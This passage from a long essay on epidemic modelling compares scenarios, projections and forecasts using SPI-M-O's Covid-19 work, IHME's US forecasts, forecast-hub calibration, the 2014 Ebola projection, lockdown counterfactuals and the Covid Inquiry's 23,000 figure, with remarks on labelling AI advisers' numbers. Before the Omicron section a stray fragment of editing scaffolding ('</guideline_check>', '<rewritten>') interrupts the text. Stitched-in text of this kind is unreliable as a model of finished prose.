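Projections are hard to refute because policy or behaviour nearly always changes, and the modellers can then say that their assumptions did not hold. But according to SPI-M-O's *Medium term projections explainer* (2020), a new measure takes one to two weeks to affect hospital admissions and three to four weeks to affect deaths. The first three weeks of a projection of deaths are therefore close to a forecast, whatever the government does, and anybody can check them against the recorded deaths.

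SPI-M-O's *Medium term projections draft 14 October 2020* (2020) includes the standard warning that "no likelihood is attached" to the reasonable worst case, so a planner cannot tell whether it is a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand outcome. Events can still show that it was too mild. A week later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) reported that infections, admissions and deaths in England were all exceeding the worst case then in use.

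SPI-M-O also changed its own terms. Its *COVID-19 short term forecasts 10 May 2020* (2020) used "forecasts" for extensions of current trends. By October the committee was calling a similar product a projection, and it later added that projections were neither forecasts nor predictions.

The same curve can be a forecast, a projection, a scenario or a worst case. Suppose 200 people are dying each day and deaths are doubling every two weeks, so the curve reaches 1,600 deaths a day after six weeks. The government imposes restrictions at the end of the first week, and deaths peak at 900 a day in the fifth week. If the curve was a forecast, it was badly wrong. If it was a projection, it was right for about four weeks and untested after that. If it was a scenario with no new restrictions, its figure of 1,600 was never tested, because the government imposed restrictions. If it was a worst case for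 hospital planning, it was adequate, because deaths stayed below 1,600 a day.

### The chart of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020 Whitty and Vallance presented slides on television before Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, to start on 5 November. One slide showed four modelling groups' curves for daily deaths over the coming winter. The highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, passed 4,000 a day, as the BBC reported in *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*. The curves were labelled in capital letters as scenarios, not predictions or forecasts.

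SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) explains that modelling groups did the work between 9 and 19 October to help the government prepare a new worst case. They assumed that R started at 1.3 to 1.5, that winter would raise transmission by about 10%, and that the government would add nothing to the restrictions of early October. Overall, the committee put the peak in this scenario at about 2,000 deaths a day in December, half the figure that people remember.

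Two days after the briefing, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, compared the curves with actual deaths. They had no access to the underlying data, so they used software to read values off the chart. The true figure for 1 November was just over 200 deaths. The Cambridge curve gave about 1,000, Imperial's 486, the London School's 266 and Warwick's 234.

New restrictions don't explain the error in the highest curve, which came from Cambridge. The scenarios left out England's three-tier system of local restrictions, but that system began on 14 October, which by SPI-M-O's own figures was too late to change deaths by 1 November. The Cambridge curve had therefore failed even as a scenario, while two of the other three were roughly right. Nobody can judge the later part of any of the curves this way, because the lockdown removed the condition it depended on.

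In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020), the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected that the government had published the sources for the slides three days late, and that Johnson had referred to a reasonable worst case without anyone releasing its data and assumptions. In *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, its head, Humpherson (2020), asked governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they refer to it in public. Vallance (2020) responded the next day in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, which did not mention the chart. He agreed that timely publication mattered, but pointed out that his office did not own the data, which sometimes caused delays.

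SPI-M-O recommended its six-week projections as a better guide to the near future. The government had to correct one of these too. The Week's *Coronavirus* reported that officials had found an error and cut the projection's upper end for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to about 1,000. People confused this correction with the row about the other chart, which showed an outdated scenario rather than a mistaken projection.

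The government could have made its case without the 4,000 figure, because England had already passed the worst case it had planned for. In September critics had attacked Whitty for warning of 200 deaths a day by mid-November, but the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020) quotes the microbiologist Simon Clarke pointing out that England and Wales had reached about that level by the end of October.

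### The reopening of July 2021

On 19 July 2021 the government removed almost all remaining legal limits on social contact in England. Twelve days earlier, SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) had said the committee could not rule out a wave as large as January's, and could not say which of its scenarios was likely to occur. The University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity Step 4.2* (2021) set out seven scenarios, which differed in how quickly people gave up their precautions. Hospital admissions peaked at 668 a day in the mildest scenario (interval 530 to 951) and at 2,490 in the worst (1,270 to 4,760).

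On 18 July Ferguson went further, telling the BBC in *Covid: UK faces a difficult summer* that the UK was "almost certain" to reach 100,000 cases and 1,000 admissions a day. He thought double those numbers was possible but much less certain. Cases had peaked three days earlier, and they then fell sharply. They did not reach 100,000 a day until Omicron arrived in December.

He appears to have extrapolated from recent case growth. The UK had recorded more than 50,000 cases on each of the previous two days, and SPI-M-O later estimated growth over that period at 3% to 6% a day. At that rate, cases double in 12 to 23 days. This is a good projection if behaviour stays the same, but he dropped that condition, which turned it into a forecast.

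SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (September 2021) suggests several reasons for the decline: the school holidays, the end of the European football championship, warm weather, and the large number of people isolating after contact with a case. Medley said more bluntly, in remarks reported by the Jersey Evening Post, that none of the modellers had a very good explanation.

The scenarios did better. English admissions stayed between 500 and 1,000 a day from mid-July until December, close to Warwick's mildest case. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (2022), Keeling, Dyson and colleagues found that admissions up to September 2021 generally lay within their model's 95% intervals. However, they judged their own work by eye, without a statistical test, and scenarios ranging from 530 to 4,760 were likely to contain the outcome. They also conceded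 that their early work had "naively assumed" that people's behaviour would follow the legal restrictions.

In the same September statement, SPI-M-O tried to narrow the range by offering two scenarios, with R at 1.1 and 1.5, as bounds on the likely course of the next two months. Even the lower scenario meant up to about 2,000 admissions a day, a level that was never reached. When MPs later asked Medley why his committee did not say what it expected, he replied that it had famously done so in September and "got it wrong".

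### Omicron and the choice of scenarios

text's list of two stages, where it is standard.
- Ending: it ends on a fact, not a punchy line.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
By mid-December 2021 Omicron infections were doubling about every two days. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) summarised scenarios from Warwick and the London School for three levels of restriction. One was Plan B, the fairly light measures already in force. The other two were stages of that spring's reopening: Step 2, when pubs served only outdoors, and Step 1, when most shops were closed.

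| Restrictions assumed in England | Peak admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 2 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 1 | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

The government kept to Plan B. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day and deaths at around 285, the figure Aaron Bell MP put to Medley in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2022). Both peaks were below the Plan B range. Bell also compared a peak of 212,000 cases with the 600,000 to 2 million infections in the scenarios, but the comparison is unfair because many infected people never took a test.

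In the same document, SPI-M-O forecast that England was "highly likely" (80% to 90% on its published scale) to have 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year. The actual figure at the end of the year was about 2,000. The committee could make a definite forecast and be about right because it was looking only two weeks ahead and many of the infections were already under way.

A wide range of results can look like an honest statement of uncertainty and still omit the uncertainty that turns out to matter. The scenarios failed partly because both groups assumed, in every scenario, that Omicron had the same generation time (the interval between one infection and the next) as Delta, when it was actually shorter. Under the formula given earlier, R = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ), growth of 0.4 a day gives an R of 7.8 if people are exposed for four days and infectious for five, but only 4.0 if those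 periods are two days and three. In these illustrative cases, a government would have to prevent 87% of infections to stop the first epidemic and 75% to stop the second. Neither group tried to predict how people would react to the danger either, and Medley told MPs that behaviour around 15 December had changed about as much as in a lockdown.

The public argument was about severity. Analysts at JP Morgan noticed that the London School had modelled Omicron as equally severe as Delta. When they assumed a milder disease, they projected a third as many Covid patients in hospital at the end of January as at the previous winter's peak, a level they thought manageable without further restrictions. Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Medley on Twitter why ministers had not seen such a scenario. Nelson reports Medley's reply in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage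 Covid modelling committee*: "We generally model what we are asked to model." Medley added that decision-makers are generally interested only in situations that require a decision. The sociologist Robert Dingwall considered this a fundamental problem of scientific ethics.

Medley told the MPs that nobody had dictated the scenarios, and that the work had included a disease only 10% as severe as Delta. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) shows that Warwick had run four levels of severity, from 10% to 100% of Delta's. But according to a note in its annex, the summary table of 15 December used Warwick's results at 20% to 50%, so the mildest runs were missing from the table that most people would have read. Nelson was wrong to think that the modellers had ignored a mild Omicron, but he had a point about what they presented to ministers. Severity also mattered less than he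 supposed, since Warwick's model still gave a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day under Plan B at 20% of Delta's severity.

Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, argued that ministers need some idea of which scenarios are likely in order to make decisions, and that if the modellers won't supply one, people who know less will. Medley answered that the modellers' guesses might be 10% better than other people's but would still be guesses, and that once they named one scenario as the most likely, decision-makers would automatically focus on it. Camilla Holten-Møller, who led Denmark's modelling group, said her team had once named a most likely scenario and been wrong.

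I think Clark had the better of this as a matter of logic, and Medley as a matter of record.

Clark was right that ministers have to weigh the scenarios against one another, even if they do it without numbers. The September failure is a reason to distrust the modellers' probabilities, but also to record such probabilities and check them against outcomes.

### The IHME forecasts

In the United States, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts, and White House officials cited them. On 26 March 2020 it predicted about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with an interval from 38,000 to 162,000. In early April it cut the central figure to about 60,000 by August. Deaths passed that total before the end of April. On 4 May, after changing its method, IHME raised the figure to almost 135,000. By early August about 155,000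 people had died.

The original method fitted a curve to the deaths recorded so far. The curve for daily deaths was a symmetrical bell, so forecast deaths had to fall as fast as they had risen. If 30,000 people have died by the day of the peak, the curve implies a total of about 60,000. But epidemics under restrictions usually decline much more slowly than they grow. The forecast also assumed that social distancing would continue until the end of May, which made it partly a scenario.

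In April 2020, the epidemiologists Nicholas Jewell, Joseph Lewnard and Britta Jewell argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that the method had no epidemiological basis and that its intervals could mislead policymakers. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) then checked the intervals. In the first version of the model, the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% interval as much as 70% of the time, rather than the expected 5% or so.

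### Calibration

Marchant and colleagues tested calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 95% probability happen about 95% of the time. Showing overconfidence takes a long run of forecasts. One miss proves little, so Ferguson's "almost certain" is not enough to show that he was overconfident.

Average coverage can also be high when a forecast fails at the times that matter most. Suppose a team publishes a 95% interval every week for 50 weeks and 45 outcomes fall inside, which is 90%, a little low but respectable. Suppose also that the epidemic changed direction in five of those weeks, and only one of those five outcomes fell inside. The intervals were then right in 44 of the 45 steady weeks (98%), but in only one of the five weeks (20%) when a minister most needed the forecast. Something similar happened in Italy in early 2021 with the model in *A COVINDEX based on a GAM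 beta regression model* (2021). Its coverage was above 90% for the first week ahead and 85% to 90% for the second, but most of its misses came at abrupt changes, such as a sharp rise in late February.

A forecaster can also improve coverage by making the intervals uselessly wide. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) compares 30-day forecasts of one American wave. A crude random-walk model's intervals covered 86% of outcomes but averaged 306,000 cases wide. An SEIR model's intervals covered 65% and were less than half as wide. Three growth-curve models, which fit a shape to the data as IHME's did, covered only 12% to 14%. The comparison used only six starting dates in that wave, but IHME's critics would have expected the ranking.

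Forecasters therefore score width and misses together. The usual rule, one of those explained in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), gives a 95% interval from l to u a penalty of

(u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside),

where 40 is 2/0.05. An interval of 100 to 300 deaths scores 200 if 250 people die, and 200 + 40 × 10 = 600 if 310 do. An interval of 0 to 1,000 scores 1,000 either way. Lower is better, so the forecaster gains by stating the narrowest range that they honestly believe.

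### What the American hubs found

From the spring of 2020, the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and passed a combined forecast to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. Each team supplied a set of quantiles, such as the number that it thought actual deaths had a 2.5% chance of falling below. For most of the pandemic, the combined forecast was the median of the teams' answers at each quantile.

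The ensemble was rarely the most accurate for any particular place and week, but on average it beat every individual model at every horizon, according to *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence at the county* (2021). Its forecasts were precise in the short term and became less accurate towards four weeks, according to *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023). For another American ensemble, described in *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States* (2021), 95% intervals covered 88% of outcomes one week ahead, 86% at two weeks, 83% at three and 78% at four. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that errors in the Hub's forecasts of deaths were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead.

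Nearly all forecasting teams failed to predict turning points. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US*, examined about 9.7 million forecasts submitted to the Hub. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Combining models does not solve this, because if most teams extend the current trend, the median forecast extends it too.

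A sister project, the US Scenario Modeling Hub, gave all its teams the same assumptions and had them project months ahead. Howerton and colleagues (2023) rightly evaluated the assumptions and the projections separately. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until a new variant overturned them. In the periods when the assumptions were valid, the ensemble's intervals covered close to the intended share of outcomes. The models were fairly reliable about what would follow from the assumptions, but nobody could say in advance how long the assumptions would last.

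### What an AI system should attach to a number

An AI system that gives a minister a number should attach four things to it: what type of statement it is, the assumptions behind it, the date of the data, and an expiry date or event after which nobody should use it. For two of the British cases, the labels might have read:

| | October 2020 chart | Omicron, Plan B only |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Scenario for a bad winter | Scenario |
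| Assumptions | R of 1.3 to 1.5; about 10% more transmission in winter; no restrictions after early October | No further restrictions; same generation time as Delta; no new voluntary caution |
| Data date | Early to mid-October | Mid-December 2021 |
| Expiry | Any new restrictions, or deaths leaving the curve | A good estimate of generation time, or a clear change in behaviour |

By this standard, the October chart expired on 14 October, when the tiers began and before the last of the modelling was finished. The assumptions should include any that were the same in every run, because the errors in the Omicron scenarios came from those.

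Software makes these labels more necessary and easier to maintain. An AI system that condenses a 30-page paper into a paragraph may well write that deaths "could reach 4,000 a day" and leave out the rest. If an AI agent passes that figure to a program that orders ventilators, the program will treat it as a quantity to be met. The label therefore has to be stored with the number in a form the next program can read, so that a program that needs a forecast can reject a scenario. An AI system could also check every morning whether each assumption still holds. Denmark's modellers did this kind of check by hand. They published Omicron scenarios on 17 December 2021, compared them with the data on 6 January, and reported that the milder one now looked more likely.

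For forecasts, including those from software that an AI system has written, officials should also ask how often outcomes have fallen within the predicted ranges, with turning points counted separately. The record at turning points will be thin because an epidemic has few of them, and good results in steady weeks provide little evidence of how well a forecast will do at the next turning point.

There is good evidence for the objection that ministers under pressure will read any number as a forecast, however it is labelled. The label on the October slide was in capital letters, but people still argued about whether the prediction had come true. *Chapter 5* describes substantial pressure throughout the pandemic to say what would happen next. Medley, however, thought that officials had learned. The Cabinet Office used to ask which scenario was going to happen, but it had stopped by early 2022.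 He also argued that ministers could not have taken the Omicron scenarios for predictions, since they chose faster boosters and emergency wards over another lockdown. He admitted, though, that he did not see how they used the modelling.

If the objection is right, a label is not enough, and the safest course is to give ministers a real forecast. SPI-M-O came close to this on 15 December, when it put a two-week forecast with a probability in the same paper as scenarios running into spring. Advisers can also avoid showing a severe scenario alone. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on COVID-19, 25 March 2020* (2020) included both a reasonable worst case and an optimistic scenario, and a similar pair in December 2021 would have answered much of Nelson's complaint. An expiry date helps even when a minister never reads the label, because officials can withdraw the number. But forecasters will sometimes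 be wrong in public, as Ferguson was in July 2021, and a government that punishes them for it will soon get only scenarios again.

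## Counterfactuals: judging a warning that changed events

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it. Suppose modellers warn that an epidemic will kill 100,000 people if the government does nothing. The government acts, and 5,000 people die. Nobody can tell from the death toll alone whether the warning saved 95,000 lives or the modellers misjudged the disease.

Let W be the number in the warning, A the actual number, and N the number there would have been without any response. Then

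W − A = (W − N) + (N − A).

Here W − N is the error in the warning and N − A is what the response achieved. Anyone can look up W and A, but nobody can observe N, the counterfactual outcome under a different decision. A defender of the warning can therefore attribute the whole gap between W and A to the response, and a critic can attribute it all to error. An adviser who always exaggerates may have the same record as one who is always right and always obeyed.

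### The Ebola projection of 2014

In the summer of 2014 Ebola was spreading quickly in Liberia and Sierra Leone. People catch the virus from the body fluids of the sick and the dead, often while nursing relatives or preparing them for burial. Senior officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked Martin Meltzer, the agency's best-known modeller, how bad the epidemic could get if nobody did anything more, and how much extra aid would help. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published their answer that September in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*.

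The forecast came from a compartment model in an Excel spreadsheet, whose inputs were adjusted until its curve matched the cases reported up to late August. Cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone combined were doubling about every 20 days. If neither policy nor behaviour changed, the model gave 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. The January figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. In the 112 days between the two dates, 8,000 cases become about 390,000 if they double every 20 days, but only about 106,000 if they double every 30. The model's figure was higher than either, presumably because Liberia's faster epidemic made up a growing share of the total.

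Many cases never entered the official count. To correct for this, the team used the model to estimate how many hospital beds Ebola patients were occupying on 28 August. Experts thought the real number was about 2.5 times as high. Multiplying 550,000 by 2.5 gives the famous figure of 1.4 million. The team based this correction on a single day and warned that it could change substantially over time. In January CDC lowered it to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone (*Questions and Answers*, 2015).

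By mid-January there had been about 21,000 reported cases. The Associated Press article *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* put the error at a factor of 65, but that compares an estimate of all cases with a count of reported ones. The projection for reported cases was about 26 times too high. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives the final count for the whole region, including Guinea, as 28,610.

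Meltzer defended the projection by saying that it assumed no further action. "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong," he told Popular Science in *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*. The original paper had already said that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as promised aid arrived, and it included a scenario in which the epidemic ended once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in safer community settings. However, the paper also conceded that three months might be a more suitable limit for such projections, and 20 January was almost five months after its last data.

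The warning seems to have had an effect. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that CDC's leaders and other American officials used it, among other information, when they recommended a rapid increase in aid. Ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. CDC's *Questions and Answers* had described the figures as "a warning and a call to action", and Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization (WHO), a former colleague of Meltzer's, thought the worst-case figures had "galvanized countries". But Aaron King, a modeller at the University of Michigan, worried that people lose confidence in public health when officials raise false alarms. David Ozonoff, an environmental health professor, objected that calling an estimate's purpose motivational amounts to calling it unscientific. A frightening estimate may help raise money, but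 officials need an accurate one to decide how many beds to build and where.

### How much the response explains

The epidemic began to decline before most of the new aid could have had any effect. About half of Liberia's cases were in Montserrado County, which includes the capital, Monrovia. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) examined treatment unit admissions, laboratory tests and the number of bodies collected in the county. All three fell by more than half after peaking in mid-September, around the time CDC was preparing its projection for publication.

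The American military built 11 treatment units in Liberia, and all but one opened after 22 December. Together they treated 28 patients, according to a New York Times investigation reported by Stars and Stripes. Jeremy Konyndyk, who headed the US aid agency's Ebola response, defended the programme by saying that nobody knows where a fire will break out, but a fire station has to be there when it does. That is a reasonable defence of building the units, but those that opened after 22 December could not have caused a decline that began in September.

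Other parts of the response had started much earlier. The number of beds for Ebola patients in Montserrado rose from fewer than 100 to more than 500 between June and October, and Red Cross teams had been collecting bodies since late July. In Lofa County, in the north, the treatment centre grew from 10 beds in June to about 100 by mid-August. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* (Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues, 2017) estimated that isolating patients there led each of them to infect 62% fewer people, and that the share of patients seeking care roughly doubled during the outbreak.

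The extra beds alone were not enough. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a model that included the real increase in beds but assumed people's behaviour stayed the same. When fitted to cases from June and July, the model gave at least 13,411 cases by 1 November in half of its simulations. Funk and colleagues counted 466 confirmed and probable cases in the whole outbreak. So the no-change assumption failed, but in Lofa it failed because local people and aid workers had acted weeks before CDC published anything.

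There is also evidence that the projection would have been too high even without a response. Chowell and colleagues found that in individual districts, growth usually fell below exponential after a few rounds of infection. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, this happened by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Most Ebola transmission happens within extended families, so a chain of infection soon runs short of people to infect. Frightened neighbours also become more careful. The national totals still looked exponential because the virus kept reaching new districts.

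Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019), in *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, tested whether the epidemic could have ended without any intervention because it ran out of people at unusually high risk. Their model matched the total case counts well, but only by assuming a small group whose risk of infection was more than 1,000 times everyone else's. Health workers' risk was only about 100 times as high. They concluded that changes in behaviour and other interventions had probably played a major part.

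CDC used its own model to estimate N. The model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October with no further action, and the country reported 6,525. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) refitted the model to the real counts and calculated what would have happened if no patients had been in treatment units or safer community settings from 23 September. This added 9,097 cases, a little over half of the gap between the projection and the reported count. The paper does not discuss the remaining cases, which number more than 7,000. Some of these may reflect measures taken before 23 September, and some are probably due to error in the original projection.

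Even the 9,097 is doubtful, because Washington and Meltzer had no count of how many patients were in each setting. They adjusted the share of patients in each setting until the model's curve matched the reported cases. If cases had fallen for some other reason, such as families avoiding one another, the fitted model would have had more patients in isolation, and they would have attributed the decline to isolation.

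The same difficulty affects a defence that 24 scientists made in *Nature*. They argued that the gap between case counts and the modelled baseline was one of the earliest signs that the response was working, according to Medical Xpress' *Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work* (2014). The gap is a sign of this only if the baseline was right, because case counts also diverge from a baseline that was too high.

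As with SPI-M-O's projections of deaths, the first few weeks provide a better test. On 7 October Alessandro Vespignani's group at Northeastern University projected 6,900 to 34,400 cases in Liberia by 24 October and 9,400 to 47,000 by 31 October. WHO had recorded 6,535 cases by 25 October (Butler, 2014, *Models overestimate Ebola cases*). Vespignani called the projection a worst case that assumed containment would fail, but aid sent in response could hardly have changed the reported total within 17 days.

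Other forecasters had already seen the same problem. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* describes weekly forecasts that assumed no change. By 28 September, both these forecasts and a version that assumed some improvement had overestimated Liberia's cases for six weeks in a row. CDC had checked its own model's estimates about two weeks beyond its data and found them within 9% in both countries, which was reassuring about its estimates for September but not those for January.

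The response and people's own caution probably account for much of the gap, but the assumption of steady exponential growth was already failing. This was a common problem. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien et al.) found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no further measures were too high. Forecasts that included some slowing of growth had about 90% less error, though this doesn't tell us why growth slowed.

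### Deaths averted by lockdowns

Researchers who evaluate a past policy, like those who judge a warning, have to estimate what would have happened without it. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* that lockdowns and other measures had averted 3.1 million deaths (interval 2.8 million to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020. They attributed most of this to lockdowns, which they estimated had reduced R by 81%.

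The team worked backwards from recorded deaths to infections. In their model, R could change only on the dates when a government introduced a measure, and each measure multiplied R by some factor. Suppose that R really fell smoothly from 3.5 to 0.7 over three weeks as people became more cautious, while the government introduced four measures, ending with a lockdown. Deaths follow infections by several weeks and by varying intervals, so it is hard to tell a smooth fall from a series of steps using the data. R stays constant in the model after the last measure, so the last step must bring it down to whatever level fits the long decline in deaths. The estimated effect of the lockdown therefore includes any effect of caution that the earlier steps have not accounted for.

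Soltesz and colleagues made this criticism in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, which *Nature* published in December 2020. Their main example was Sweden, where R fell without a lockdown. Flaxman's model allowed the effect of the last measure to differ between countries. In Sweden that measure was a ban on public events. In the model, the ban accounted for most of the fall in Sweden but had little effect elsewhere. Swedes were more likely changing their behaviour for other reasons.

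This criticism mainly concerns how the credit is divided, but the total also depends on a doubtful counterfactual. The 11 countries have about 375 million people. If roughly 1% of infected people die, more than 3 million deaths means more than 300 million infections by early May. For that to happen, people would have had to carry on as normal while most people they knew fell ill. Governments may still have prevented a very large number of deaths, but the 3.1 million includes deaths that people would have prevented by changing their own behaviour.

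### The Covid Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The Covid Inquiry published its report on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. The executive summary claimed that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. Newspapers led with the figure of 23,000, as in Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults 'lack of urgency' for 'thousands of deaths'* (2025).

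The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues, also from Imperial. The Inquiry converted it into a number of deaths by comparing the estimate with the actual toll, which implies that toll was about 48,000.

On 19 February 2026 Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry. He thought that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of a model that rested on unavoidable assumptions. He also objected that the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. He had checked with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, which the paper had not made explicit. He said that he was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdown.

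For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that infections quadrupled each week before 16 March and doubled in the week of voluntary measures. Starting from 1,000 new infections a day on 9 March, there would be 4,000 on 16 March and 8,000 on 23 March, when lockdown began and infections started to fall. If both sets of measures had come a week earlier, infections would have peaked at 2,000 a day, or 75% lower. If only the lockdown had come a week earlier, they would have peaked at 4,000, or 50% lower. The second reduction is smaller because moving only the lockdown removes a week in which growth had already slowed, instead of a week of unrestrained growth.

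Ben Connah, secretary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). He accepted that "established" was "too definitive", and pointed out that the main report had used "estimated" and "could have". He wrote that the Inquiry had based its finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier on all the evidence, not on one model. He promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He noted that the paper had not made the voluntary measures clear, and wrote that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position", because the main report had explained that such modelling is uncertain and depends on assumptions.

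Connah addresses Humpherson's objection about certainty, but not the one about the voluntary measures. The 23,000 figure is an estimate for a different policy from the one in the summary, and wider error bars would not correct that. The mistake probably makes the effect of the lockdown alone look too large. It does little to weaken the broader case for acting earlier, since the voluntary measures were also a form of action.

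Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford University went further, arguing that the Inquiry had criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts and then treated a "what if" as a historical fact. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that they also objected that the work was not peer-reviewed. That seems mistaken, because *Science Translational Medicine* had published the paper by Knock and colleagues in 2021, although peer review could not have made the counterfactual observable.

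### What to score an AI adviser on

In a simulator, developers can see what would have happened without an AI system's advice. They run the same outbreak with and without the advice, then subtract one death toll from the other. Researchers have trained and compared AI systems for epidemic policy in this way. But the result is only true of the simulator, because it depends on built-in assumptions about how people behave when nobody gives them orders.

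Suppose people in one simulator never change their behaviour unless the government tells them to, and an early lockdown prevents 300,000 deaths. In another, they become cautious as deaths rise, and the same lockdown prevents 60,000. If the developers treat the lockdown's harm as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, an AI system trained in the first simulator will learn to recommend it and one trained in the second will learn not to. Each will score well in its own simulator. If the developers estimated the effect of lockdowns with a model like Flaxman's, the score will also depend on that model's assumptions.

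The Ebola Forecasting Challenge, a competition set up in June 2015, had a similar limitation. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* describes how the organisers used simulated epidemics from a detailed model of Liberia, because the real epidemic was over in most places. They could vary the quality of the data and the strength of the response, which helps identify the methods that break down when data are poor. But a high score showed only that a team could predict the output of the organisers' model.

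Officials can test an adviser on real outbreaks if it records in advance its assumptions and what it expects to happen if they fail. CDC partly did this. Alongside its projection of 1.4 million cases, it predicted that the epidemic would start to decline once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safer settings. Washington and Meltzer later estimated that the share in Liberia was 55% during weeks when cases were already falling. Either the threshold was too high, the estimate was too low, or people were protecting themselves in ways that the model left out. Counting the patients in each setting would have helped to decide between these explanations. No count could have tested the projection of 1.4 million once aid began to arrive.

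An AI adviser should also make predictions for the next week or two. If these repeatedly miss in the same direction, as forecasts for Liberia did in August and September 2014, officials should distrust its longer projections. The adviser should not be allowed to attribute the misses to a response that had not yet had time to work.

A government can find out what a measure achieves by introducing it in some places before others, ideally in random order. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues did this with an Ebola vaccine in Guinea in 2015, in a trial reported in *The Lancet*. They randomly assigned groups of patients' contacts to be vaccinated immediately or after 21 days. The groups that waited showed what would have happened without the vaccine. A government can't do this with a national lockdown in an emergency, but it could randomise the order in which districts reopen or receive extra testing.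 The comparison is less clear if people travel between districts or start taking precautions before their turn.

An AI agent that distributes vaccines itself could make such comparisons harder. If it always supplies the districts where it expects the most cases, those districts may still have more cases than the others, even if the vaccine works well. When there isn't enough vaccine for everyone at once, officials can have the agent draw lots among districts with similar forecasts.

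## How model-based advice was challenged

Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision, so the best time to find a mistake in a model is before ministers act on it. During Covid-19, people tried to do this in four ways. Programmers checked whether the code worked as described. Modellers compared results from separate models. Scientists from other fields disputed the assumptions, and ministers questioned their advisers. These checks find different mistakes. Bug-free code will still give a bad answer if somebody enters the wrong doubling time, and another modeller may well make the same error.

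### Checking the code

Imperial published Report 9, which compared mitigation and suppression, without releasing the code of CovidSim, the simulation behind it. Ferguson said that month that the program was thousands of lines of undocumented code he had written more than 13 years earlier. The team released a version in late April 2020, after professional programmers had helped to rewrite it. Outsiders therefore could not inspect the program while the government was deciding on lockdown.

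Many people who read CovidSim's code were appalled. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) quotes software engineers who called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". One complaint was that the program could give different results when run twice with the same settings. Some variation is normal because CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, and modellers average many runs to account for it. But a program that starts from the same random numbers should give exactly the same results each time, and CovidSim did not always do so.

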